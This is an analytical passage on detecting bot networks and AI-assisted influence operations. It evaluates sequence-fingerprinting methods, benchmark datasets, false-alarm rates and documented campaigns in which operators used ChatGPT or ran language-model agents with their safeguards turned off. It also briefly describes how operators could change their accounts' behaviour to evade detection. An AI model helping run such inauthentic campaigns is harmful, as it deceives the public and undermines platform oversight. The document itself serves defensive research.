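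One such difference in fox8 is subject matter. Many of the bots' self-descriptions mention cryptocurrency or blockchain because the campaign promoted them. When Wang and colleagues gave TRACE-Bot only the profile text, it still classified 91.9% of the accounts correctly. The paper's example of a successful detection is an account with a cryptocurrency-themed name and a description full of related hashtags. A classifier that had learned to associate these words with bots would do well on fox8, but it might flag genuine cryptocurrency enthusiasts and miss a political campaign.

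The human and bot data also differ in age. Yang and Menczer took their human accounts from four older collections whose tweets predated ChatGPT by years. The human tweets were therefore unlikely to contain generated text, but the two groups came from different periods. TRACE-Bot's profile data include each account's creation date. Some of the bots were created in 2023, later than any of the human accounts could have been, so the date alone could identify them. Most of the bots were over seven years old, so this shortcut would identify only some of them. Twitter may also have supplied different profile fields when the two sets of data were collected, which would give further clues about which accounts were bots.

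BotSim-24 must contain different shortcuts, because it lacks most of the Twitter profile fields that Wang and colleagues describe, such as follower counts and verification badges. Qiao and colleagues reached at most 77.5% with the numerical data they tested, so usernames and self-descriptions are a more likely source of the 99.0%. Real people wrote these for the human accounts and a language model wrote them for the bots, so a classifier might recognise that model's style but not another's.

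The choice of communities is an even simpler clue. According to the published totals, 327 of the 1,000 simulated accounts were active in a community called GlobalTalk, compared with only 15 of the 1,907 real users, so about 96% of the accounts active there were simulated. TRACE-Bot may not have used this information, but a detector could easily separate the two groups by differences like this one, which are unrelated to automation.

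### Coordination and behaviour change on fox8

Ariyarathne and colleagues tested their behaviour-change classifier on fox8 too, along with three methods that look for coordination between accounts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Same retweets | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Same times of activity | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Same hashtags | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

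The hashtag method wrongly flagged no accounts but found only about a fifth of the bots. Matching retweets or times of activity found essentially all of them. Tracking changes in behaviour did almost as well, although its F1 ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 depending on how the team divided each account's history and measured the changes.

The behaviour-change result may have little to do with the order of actions. Ariyarathne and colleagues compared how much each account's actions changed over time and found similar distributions for bots and humans. The clearer difference was in content, where bots more often changed which features their posts contained, such as links, hashtags and mentions. Content therefore probably contributed more to the result, although the team measured these distributions with different settings from those of its best classifier and did not report separate scores for actions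 and content.

The age of the human data also makes the two scores of 0.99 hard to trust. If a person's tweets in the dataset end in 2018, none of them can be a retweet of a post from 2023 or coincide with the bots' activity. Ariyarathne and colleagues attribute the timing method's success partly to the bots' timelines being noticeably different from the humans', and a gap of several years would make the two groups easier to tell apart.

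Matching retweets and matching times both did much worse on the 32 influence campaigns, whose control accounts were active during the same periods. Those campaigns also used a wider range of tactics than fox8, so the dates of the human tweets may not explain the whole drop.

The high rate of replies within the botnet is better evidence that the fox8 accounts were coordinated. Yang and Menczer's comparison group for that figure had posted the giveaway phrase during the same months, which avoids the problem of different dates. However, accounts that happened to mention ChatGPT are less likely to know one another than members of a genuine cryptocurrency community.

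### Why generated text did not hide the botnet

ChatGPT wrote new sentences for the accounts, but the operator still needed them to promote the same websites and projects. The accounts also followed one another, retweeted similar posts and had similar profiles, none of which depended on the wording of their tweets.

The accounts were much less conspicuous when examined individually. Botometer gave almost all of them human-like scores, and its recall was close to zero. Yang and Menczer point out that its training predated ChatGPT's release and that it was not designed to recognise such bots. Even so, the result resembles that for the Rome bots, which BotOrNot mostly missed but which were easy to find as a group.

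An operator could change most of the things that exposed fox8. For example, the accounts did not need to follow one another, and they could have promoted the websites without retweeting the same posts. But each change would reduce the engagement the accounts could give one another, and the operator would have to weigh that loss against the lower risk of detection.

### From a test set to a real platform

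Yang and Menczer also tested a detector on accounts outside fox8, the dataset they had used to develop it. They averaged the scores that OpenAI's text classifier gave each account's tweets and chose the threshold that worked best on fox8, where F1 was 0.84. When they applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 (41%). They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious.

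Very short tweets caused many of these false alarms, and a sequence method would make different mistakes. But the test shows that a method can score well on fox8 and still perform poorly elsewhere. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ariyarathne and colleagues tried their methods on a random sample of current accounts.

The 1,140 bots in fox8 all seem to come from one operator, so these tests only show how well a detector finds more accounts from a botnet it has already seen. BotSim-24 has a similar limit, because all of its bots come from one simulation and one language model. More accounts from either source would make the scores more precise, but would not show whether the scores hold for another operator's accounts.

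Both datasets also lack an important case: a real campaign in which a language model decides what each account does, such as the network that Anthropic reported in 2025. In fox8, the operator's software apparently chose the types of action, and ChatGPT wrote the text. In BotSim-24, the model helped choose the actions, but the researchers matched the accounts' activity to that of real users, and no human could respond.

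Newer simulations could help fill this gap. BotVerse, by Allegrini and Spognardi, lets model-driven agents react to live content from the social network Bluesky without posting there. A simulation can record exactly which accounts belong to a campaign, but its other accounts also have to be realistic.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted their model-written campaigns into both real Telegram messages and a simulation of the channels. Among the real messages, a detector that compared meaning across languages found the loud campaigns but missed the quiet ones. In the simulation, every detector failed because the background messages were about 40 times as similar in meaning to one another as the real ones were. The test covered text, links and timing rather than action sequences, but a digital DNA comparison would have the same problem if the simulated background accounts all behaved alike.

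A more informative test of sequence methods would train a detector on one operator's accounts and test it on another's. The human accounts used for comparison would need to come from the same weeks as the operators' accounts, discuss the same topics and have similar numbers of posts. Researchers could also report how well a detector performs with only profiles, only post counts or only the mix of actions. If a count of replies worked as well as the full sequence, the order of the actions would have added nothing to detection.

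## Documented operations and how they were found

Governments, platforms and AI companies have reported real campaigns in which a language model ran the accounts, which fox8 and BotSim-24 lack, and others that used a model mostly for office work. The public reports describe the people and messages involved but contain little about the order in which accounts acted. Any judgement about what a sequence fingerprint would have caught is therefore an inference, as the last column of the table indicates.

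| Operation | What the AI did | Accounts | What exposed it | Could a sequence fingerprint have found it? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bot farm, 2024 | invented profiles | 968 on X | a US investigation | plausibly, if the software gave accounts a common routine |
| "Dark Clark", Russia, 2026 | wrote internal reports and some forgeries | an invented director and a think tank | ChatGPT logs | almost certainly not |
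| "Bogus Bylines", Iran, 2026 | helped write articles | seven invented journalists, plus commenting accounts | ChatGPT logs | not the journalists, perhaps the commenters |
| Iranian agents, 2026 | opened and ran accounts | no exact figure | not stated | uncertain |
| IntelEye agents, Israel, 2026 | ran accounts and left comments | about 1,000 working, by the company's count | not stated | perhaps |
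| Bot farm on X, 2026 | not stated | about 200,000 | X's own investigation, method not stated | probably the farm, but not its purpose |

### The bot farm of 2024

In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. RT, Russia's state-run news network, had developed the farm, and the Federal Security Service, an intelligence agency, operated it. The operators used AI to create fictitious profiles, often of supposed Americans, and used them to promote messages that supported the Russian government's aims.

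Investigators must have found the accounts before the search, because they had to identify them to request it. The FBI and its partners in Canada and the Netherlands also published an advisory about the software so that platforms and researchers could recognise it elsewhere. X suspended the remaining accounts.

This operation looks most like the botnets that Cresci and colleagues designed Social Fingerprinting to detect. It was almost the same size as the Rome botnet, and it used a single system. If that system gave many accounts the same routine, their strings would probably have shared long substrings.

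An analyst would still have needed a way to collect the accounts. The Rome researchers could start from one candidate's retweeters, but if a farm promoted different messages in separate discussions, most of its accounts might never have appeared in the same sample.

### Invented journalists and a think tank

The two operations in OpenAI's October 2026 report relied much less on large numbers of accounts. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly led a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). It recruited local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and who wrote much of its published material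 themselves. A detector of generated text would have correctly classified that material as human-written.

The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports discussed pay scales and decisions about hiring and firing. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that this content led OpenAI to conclude that the group probably controlled the centre, rather than merely working for it or observing it. Neither article covers what first drew OpenAI's attention to the accounts.

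AI-generated forgeries were a smaller part of the work. In one fake audio clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

The operation's widest-reaching success needed no bots. The Russians reported that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera.

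A sequence fingerprint would almost certainly have missed all this. An invented director has no similar accounts to match, and the staff were real people who thought they were doing honest research. A forged letter to a school does not appear in any account's string. Whoever spread the audio clips may have used a group of accounts that an analyst could have compared, but Johnson and NPR do not say how many accounts spread them.

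NPR also reports that OpenAI compared the think tank to a 2020 operation that posed as an independent news outlet and was linked to the Internet Research Agency. Schneider and colleagues detected the Agency's trolls on Reddit from their habit of starting threads. The same kind of organisation can therefore run some operations that leave a recognisable pattern of actions and others that leave almost none.

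OpenAI called the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines". Its operators posed as seven invented journalists to pitch articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and used ChatGPT to help polish the text. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of them under four of the invented names. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can publish without prior review. OpenAI thought the operation looked like a commercial firm's campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm.

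A hundred articles among seven people is about 14 each. If A stands for publishing an article, each journalist's string is a row of about 14 As, which would match the record of any genuine freelancer who had published as much. A network linking writers to outlets would be more informative, because it would show several newcomers placing work with the same few editors. But genuine Middle East specialists also write for the same outlets, so an editor would need other reasons to be suspicious.

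The same operation also posted comments in bulk on social media, which OpenAI's report covers separately. The commenting accounts would suit a sequence method much better than the journalists would, if an analyst could find enough of these accounts with long histories.

OpenAI's impact ratings show most clearly how much the false fronts mattered. On its scale from 1 to 6, few campaigns score above 1 or 2, but OpenAI gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. It also found that planting stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than spreading them through fake social media accounts. The ratings reflect reach and reactions such as official denials, not whether anybody changed their mind. Even so, a detector that finds large botnets could miss the operations that matter most.

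### Agents that ran the accounts

The September 2026 investigation by Frenkel and colleagues describes campaigns in which, according to US officials, language-model agents handled every stage, from opening the accounts to coordinating their messages. The groups responsible used Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify, and in most cases turned off the safeguards.

A syndicated version of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), traces the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups and two others to private Israeli companies. It gives little detail about the Chinese campaign. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. They gained nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year.

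One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its AI agents commented on posts about Israel's coming election. A US security official said the agents had created thousands of accounts. In the Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), the company says it instead bought 10,000 existing accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and gave agents control of them as defensive research into how people could misuse such models. It denies running influence campaigns.

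The syndicated article does not say how anyone found these accounts. It calls the campaigns crude and says they caught the attention of US intelligence, technology companies and security experts, who then identified those responsible. "Crude" could refer to repetitive posts, synchronised actions or careless registration, each of which would imply a different method of detection.

If IntelEye bought its accounts instead of creating them, a fingerprint might find two clues that new accounts would lack. If the accounts came with posts by earlier owners, their behaviour probably changed when the agents took over, which the behaviour-change classifier is designed to detect. Accounts that a seller had produced in bulk might also share long runs of actions from before the sale. But such a match would reveal a common supplier, whose other customers might have nothing to do with the campaign.

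Because the agents mostly comment, their strings would be alike but also less informative. Suppose two unrelated accounts have each taken 300 actions, of which 95% are comments and the rest are split evenly between two other types. Arratia and colleagues' estimate puts the longest match expected by chance at about 95 letters, almost a third of each string. A detector could easily group the agents together, but it might put people who mostly comment in the same group.

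Sequence methods would have one advantage over searching for a common message. IntelEye's accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, so grouping accounts by opinion would have split the network in two. Sequence methods compare the order of action types, regardless of the opinions posted, so they could have grouped the accounts as one network.

The Iranian accounts may have been easier to detect from the people they tagged than from the order of their actions. If hundreds of supposed Americans in different cities kept tagging the same journalists, a coordination network built from those tags could have linked the accounts. The syndicated article does not report how often the accounts tagged the same people.

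Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the New York Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". This is a reasonable warning about what the software can do, but it doesn't show that the accounts in these campaigns blended in. Their operators may not have seriously tried to vary the accounts' behaviour.

### The 200,000 accounts on X

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X said 200 of them had posted in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" about American AI and energy policy (quoted in TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, 2026). These 200 accounts posted that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid, and some posted cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich.

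X credited its safety team with finding the fake accounts, according to Nitzberg (2026) in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. In the quoted statement, X does not explain how the team found them or say whether a language model wrote their posts. TechRadar notes that X also gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the accounts' reach, or what the other 199,800 or so accounts were doing.

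The 200 accounts are 0.1% of the farm's 200,000, so the announcement does not show that the rest were trying to influence American energy policy. Most could have posted ordinary spam, since Ichikawa and colleagues found almost no political claims in the coordinated posts they studied on Japanese X.

Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a researcher at Clemson University checked the accounts X had blamed for the opposition to data centres and found that most had received no engagement. This was an outside check on the accounts' influence, made after X had exposed them.

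If shared software ran the farm, X could probably have found much of it with a sequence fingerprint. An outside researcher who started from the data-centre debate would have had a harder task. If 20,000 accounts had taken part in the debate, including all 200 from the farm, Social Fingerprinting would have flagged about 194 of the bots and 380 genuine users at the error rates from the Rome test. The actual results might have been worse, because the 200 accounts were a small part of the farm and may not have shared a routine.

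The lack of engagement would also weaken methods that rely on other users' reactions. With the states that Luceri and colleagues used, an account that everybody ignores never changes state, so its behavioural policy adds no information beyond its mix of actions. The same would be true of many genuine accounts with few followers.

### What each kind of evidence shows

Logs kept by a model's provider can reveal an operator's intentions, which an account's public sequence of actions does not show. In June 2026, OpenAI reported a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that also criticised American data centres. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes users who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. Someone reading only the posts could not have seen that the prompts were in Chinese. According to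 OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), a second group asked for content criticising US tariffs and specified that it should include President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. The data-centre group and X's bot farm both criticised data centres, but this does not show that they were connected.

Operators also reveal themselves through routine paperwork. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese propagandists used ChatGPT in 2025 to write performance reviews of their work. DiResta writes that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. In the Dark Clark case, the users asked about Politology, a successor to the Russian mercenary company Wagner, far more often than about any other Russian organisation, but Johnson notes that OpenAI did not attribute the operation to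 a particular government agency.

Provider logs contain timing evidence too. An earlier group of probably Chinese accounts used ChatGPT at times that matched business hours in mainland China, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025). An operator can schedule posts for an American morning, which changes when the public accounts post but not when staff write prompts. This timing evidence may also disappear if agents send the prompts automatically.

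A provider can see from these logs what a user asked for, but not necessarily whether anybody posted the result. The logs can also be misleading, because users may exaggerate in reports to their superiors. OpenAI found that the Russians had taken credit for events they did not cause. It therefore needed outside evidence, such as the Peruvian news item, to judge what had happened.

Operators also move between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a campaign Anthropic exposed that year to the actor behind one that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Anthropic's published details made the connection possible, so sharing findings can help companies track operators who switch providers.

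Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, points out in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* that an operator can run an open model on private hardware, where no company can shut it down. There would then be no provider logs to search.

Leaked model output exposed fox8, and other operations have leaked it too. The Decoder describes campaigns in OpenAI's first report on influence operations (2024) whose operators accidentally posted OpenAI messages. Some of the campaigns also replied to their own posts to simulate interest. Operators can easily delete a leaked message once they notice it, but deleting the replies would also remove the apparent engagement.

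Platforms have evidence that remains useful when an operation changes its language model, such as registration details and login history, and they can use it to connect accounts whose public behaviour looks independent. Outside researchers can seldom get this data, so they cannot easily check a claim like X's. Public behaviour is less revealing, but anybody who can collect it can repeat the analysis. In these cases, outsiders used it mainly to check claims or debunk messages, as when Lupa Media's fact-checkers investigated a video falsely accusing Ecuador's government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine.

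The published cases are not a representative sample of influence operations. OpenAI can report only campaigns that use its own models, and its reports include many operators who left revealing prompts. Careful operators with private models are less likely to appear in them. No sequence fingerprint is known to have exposed any of the cases here, but this is weak evidence against the method because the reports on the bot farm on X and the 2026 agents do not describe how investigators found the accounts.

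Sequence comparison might be most useful after other evidence has exposed part of a network. OpenAI connected the group that criticised tariffs to probably inauthentic social media accounts. An analyst with a confirmed list of such accounts could look for others whose strings are similar or whose habits changed in similar ways. The classifier by Ariyarathne and colleagues did well at nearly this task, which suggests that sequence comparison could help uncover more of a bot farm. The method would be little use against seven journalists who each have their own byline and no other accounts.

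## False alarms, disputed labels and access to data

With the error rates from its Rome test, Social Fingerprinting would flag mostly genuine users on a platform where 1% of accounts were bots. Among 100,000 accounts, it would correctly flag 0.972 × 1,000 = 972 bots and wrongly flag 99,000 × 18/942 = 1,892 genuine users. Its precision would be 972 / 2,864, or 34%.

In general, if b is the share of bots, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate,

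precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)].

| Share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,600 | 955 | 98% |
| 15% | 14,580 | 1,624 | 90% |
| 1% | 972 | 1,892 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 1,909 | 5% |

To reach 90% precision when 1% of accounts are bots, the detector could flag at most 108 of the 99,000 people, or about one in 900. The 2017 tests were too small to establish a rate that low. Unsupervised fingerprinting flagged none of the 468 people in the Amazon set, but that result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.64%, or about 630 of the 99,000.

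Checking the flagged accounts with a second method helps if the two methods make unrelated mistakes. A second test that caught 90% of bots and flagged 5% of people would reduce the list to about 875 bots and 95 people. But a sequence test and a test for shared retweets could both flag fans who retweet the same singer all day.

### Why the error rates would not stay fixed

The calculation above assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same whatever the mix of accounts. That is reasonable for a classifier that scores each account separately against a fixed threshold. But Social Fingerprinting sets its cutoff using the whole set of accounts, so an account's result can change if the analyst collects a different set.

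Suppose 1% of the 99,000 people only retweet, and each has at least 2,000 tweets. These 990 people share a run of 2,000 Ts. If the 1,000 bots share a run of only 400 letters, the steepest drop on the LCS curve comes where the group of retweeters ends. The detector would flag the 990 people and miss the bots. An analyst could still find the botnet by removing the retweeters and running the method again, but would first have to recognise that the original list was wrong.

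The bots also become harder to find if they belong to several operators. Twenty botnets of 50 accounts each would not produce the long plateau that one botnet of 1,000 does.

MCC can rise with the share of bots even if the error rates stay the same, because false alarms make up a smaller part of the flagged accounts. At the Rome error rates, it would rise from 0.57 with 1% bots to 0.90 with 10%. The rise that Cresci and colleagues found as they added more bots therefore does not show that the error rates improved.

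### Who gets flagged by mistake

People who mostly repost are the clearest false-alarm risk for a detector that compares strings of tweet types. If two unrelated people each have 3,200 tweets, 98% of them retweets, they have about a 4% chance of sharing a run of more than 400 letters, the detector's cutoff for the Rome set. Among 1,000 such people, about 20,000 pairs would exceed that cutoff.

Legitimate groups that act together, such as fans and activists, can match in both the sequence and the timing of their actions. So can public bodies that coordinate their messages in an emergency, a case Mannocci and colleagues mention. Their survey of 125 papers found none on coordination that was authentic, spontaneous and harmless, so it gives no estimate of how often detectors flag such coordination. They also warn that someone could use detectors to silence minorities, and that dissidents may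 have good reasons to hide who they are.

Declared bots can lead to a different kind of mistake. Some warn of earthquakes or answer customers, and journalists, academics and companies automate routine posts, according to First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'*. A detector that flags such an account has correctly found automation, but an analyst who then counts the account as part of an influence operation has made an error.

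Adding a generated-text score, as TRACE-Bot does, raises the risk of false alarms for people who write with AI help. A tweet-type string alone does not. Suppose 10% of the 99,000 people let a chatbot polish their posts, and all 1,000 bots post generated text. A perfect detector of generated text would flag 10,900 accounts, of which only 9% would be bots. Better text detection would not reduce these false alarms, because the detector would already be right about every post.

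### How far to trust the labels

Error rates also depend on who decided which accounts were bots. The two judges in the 2017 study were postgraduate students, and a PhD student settled their disagreements. Cresci and colleagues measured how well the two students agreed with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of accounts on which they agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.824 for the candidate's retweeters and 0.351 for the accounts that posted Amazon links.

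The second figure is much lower partly because the two groups had different shares of bots. In the Amazon group, about 89% of accounts were ultimately labelled bots. If each student labelled that share as bots, they would have agreed on 81% of accounts by chance, and a kappa of 0.351 implies that they actually agreed on about 88%. The same calculation for the retweeters, about half of whom were bots, gives 91% agreement.

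The Amazon labels are even less reliable. An agreement rate of 88% implies about 65 disputed accounts out of 520, more than the roughly 56 that the team finally decided were not bots. Unsupervised fingerprinting missed 66 of the Amazon accounts labelled as bots. Some of these could belong to people who were wrongly labelled, but the paper does not compare the missed accounts with the disputed ones.

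The human accounts raise another problem. They appear to be the same people as the genuine users in the collection that Cresci and colleagues published in 2017, which Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. All of those users had tweeted the word "earthquake", because they came from earlier research on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. A single yes/no question that exploited this fact separated people from bots with 98% accuracy.

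Social Fingerprinting's strings contain no words, so it could not use that shortcut. But the finding shows that the humans were not a random sample of Twitter users, so the rate of 18 in 942 may not apply to other people.

Hays and colleagues found similar shortcuts in almost all the benchmarks they analysed. Complex classifiers trained on one collection did poorly on others, and simple rules were often enough to identify which collection a bot came from. They also cite evidence that annotators tend to think an account is a bot when they disagree with the opinions it posts. If so, a classifier trained on political accounts could learn to flag accounts that post opinions its annotators disagreed with.

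### The case against Botometer

Much of the criticism of bot research concerns Botometer, which many social scientists used to count bots. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. Where possible, they chose accounts that were easy to classify, such as openly declared bots and members of parliament.

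They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and applied a strict threshold from an earlier study. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. On a set that combined German politicians with mostly English-language bots, the share of flagged accounts that were bots fell to 24%. They checked 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged. One automatically copied her Facebook posts to Twitter, and most of the others had been inactive.

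The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27.2% of the declared bots in the main group and 7.4% of the German politicians had scores on both sides of the threshold, so a study's count of bots could depend on the day it collected the scores.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in realistic settings. Keller and Klinger had earlier estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and judged every one a false alarm. More than a fifth had tweeted only once.

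They also obtained the list of flagged accounts from a study of vaccine discussions and inspected a sample of 121. They found no sign of automation in 116. These included doctors, researchers, health organisations and at least two people who had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog. The appeal contained the word "vaccinations". The other five accounts used some automation, for example to post job vacancies, but none used it to spread claims against vaccines.

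Gallwitz and Kreil also object to counting bots with any such classifier. An optimal classifier flags an account with features x when

p(bot) × p(x | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) × p(x | human),

where p(bot) is the share of bots in the population, which is what the study is trying to measure. Suppose an account's features are five times as common among bots as among people. If half of all accounts are bots, the account is a bot with probability 83%. If 15% are bots, the probability is 47%. Researchers who expect many bots will therefore choose a threshold that finds many.

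The circularity is avoidable in principle. If researchers know the detector's error rates, they can estimate the true share of bots from the share it flags:

b = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

In the opening example, the detector flags 2.864% of accounts, and the formula correctly gives 1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to f, the false-alarm rate. Finding 18 false alarms among 942 people is consistent with a true rate of about 1.1% to 3.0%, so the share of bots could be anywhere from zero to 1.8%. Researchers would have to check a large sample by hand to narrow that range.

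Gallwitz and Kreil's strongest conclusions go beyond their evidence. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is consistent with up to 2.7% of the flagged followers, or about 7,300 accounts, being bots. Inspecting accounts individually can also miss bots. In 2017, paid judges recognised only 24% of newer bots. That risk is smaller for the vaccine sample, because Gallwitz and Kreil traced many of its accounts to named professionals. They also wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot, but the Russian bot farm exposed in 2024 contradicts this.

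### The reply

In *Demystifying Misconceptions* (journal version 2025), Cresci and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They say that bot detection is far from solved and that no detector can find every kind of bot. But they argue that the critics dismissed a whole field after testing a few supervised classifiers. This objection is fair in the case of sequence comparison, because none of the three critical papers measured Social Fingerprinting's error rates, and Botometer's mistakes do not carry over directly. For example, an account with one tweet has a one-letter string, so it cannot share a long run with another account.

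They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing the definition of a bot within their study, for instance by labelling automated news feeds as human. They add that tests on politicians and other public figures provide little evidence about ordinary users, because social media teams often run public figures' accounts.

They reply to Hays and colleagues that benchmark collections will always contain peculiarities. Accounts in a botnet share features because one operator made them for one purpose, and researchers cannot randomly sample botnets that nobody has found. This explains the bots' shared features well, but not why all the humans had tweeted "earthquake", which was a result of how the researchers chose them.

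Sequence comparison detects a botnet by its peculiarities. The unsupervised version needs no earlier examples of them, so it avoids one problem that Hays and colleagues identified. The supervised version still has that problem because it learns its threshold from a known botnet.

Four of the reply's six authors helped invent Social Fingerprinting, and another helped create BotOrNot, so they are defending their own work. But they also offer outside evidence that bot research can be useful. Platforms have removed accounts that researchers identified, and in other cases had independently removed accounts that studies found suspicious. These removals show that some detections were right, but not how many others were false alarms.

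Critics and defenders agree that researchers should check a sample of flagged accounts by hand and publish their data where they can. Cresci and colleagues also recommend several independent annotators, a public set of labelling rules, and scores for the degree of automation instead of a yes-or-no label. Giroux and colleagues note that detectors often disagree on some cases, and such scores would help with these.

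### How much history a string needs

Sequence comparison needs little data about each action. A tweet-type string requires only the type and order of an account's posts, while BLOC also needs their times and a list of the accounts it follows. The 4,929 accounts in the 2017 study had posted 11.4 million tweets, which would fit in about 11 megabytes if each were stored as one letter.

The strings must be long enough for a shared run to stand out from chance. The table applies the earlier formula for random strings to the longest match among all pairs in a group of 1,000 accounts. The last column gives the approximate length below which chance alone could produce two identical strings.

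| Mix of actions | Chance match, 200 actions each | Chance match, 3,200 actions each | Shortest usable string |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal thirds | 22 | 27 | 17 |
| 80/10/10 | 57 | 70 | 50 |
| 90/5/5 | 116 | 143 | 110 |

These figures are minimums, because real people act in streaks, which makes chance matches longer. For accounts that mostly retweet, a few hundred actions is a more realistic starting point. The bots in BotSim-24 average 49 actions, which would give this method very little to compare.

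Schneider and colleagues could detect Reddit trolls from only three actions per account, but they had labelled examples from the same campaign. An analyst without labels has to find sequences of actions that match across accounts for too long to dismiss as chance, which requires a longer history from each account.

Missing actions break up a match just as added replies do. If the analyst's copy of each timeline randomly lacks 1% of the posts, the longest run shared by two bots with the same 1,600-action script is only about 170 letters. With 10% missing, it is fewer than 30. Random gaps would hardly affect the mix of actions, so methods that count actions can work with sampled data that is too incomplete for finding long runs.

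### Getting the data

Most of this research concerns Twitter, in large part because Twitter once supplied timelines for free. X ended free access for researchers in 2023. Cresci and colleagues report that Reddit also restricted free access and that Meta announced the closure of CrowdTangle, a tool for studying Facebook and Instagram. Bot operators do not need these research interfaces because they can run accounts directly with cheap or virtual phone numbers.

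Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives eligible researchers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and covers research on systemic risks there, so a study of a campaign aimed only at American voters might not qualify. One route covers publicly accessible data, which would be enough for digital DNA. Another, through a national regulator, can extend to data that the public cannot see.

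How much this helps depends on how platforms handle requests. In 2025, Cresci and colleagues wrote that the new programmes from TikTok, Meta and Google offered much more limited access than before, and that their reviews of applications were strict and opaque. Mannocci and colleagues wrote in 2026 that access to platform data was still declining. At least some teams could still collect large datasets, since the study of spam on Japanese X covered posts up to March 2026. Researchers also still used data from Telegram's public channels that year.

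Data is easier to collect from the decentralised networks Mastodon and Bluesky, but they have far fewer users. Cresci and colleagues point out that reliable labels are also hard to get there.

Older datasets become less useful as accounts disappear. Researchers have often shared only lists of account numbers, so others must download the posts again. Hays and colleagues left out two such datasets because too much time had passed. After a platform suspends a botnet, researchers can still download posts from most of the humans on a list, but not from the suspended bots.

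Publishing only the action strings would give other researchers what they need for sequence comparison without republishing anybody's words. But the strings would not be anonymous, because a run of a few hundred actions is often unique, and anyone with access to public timelines could match it to an account.
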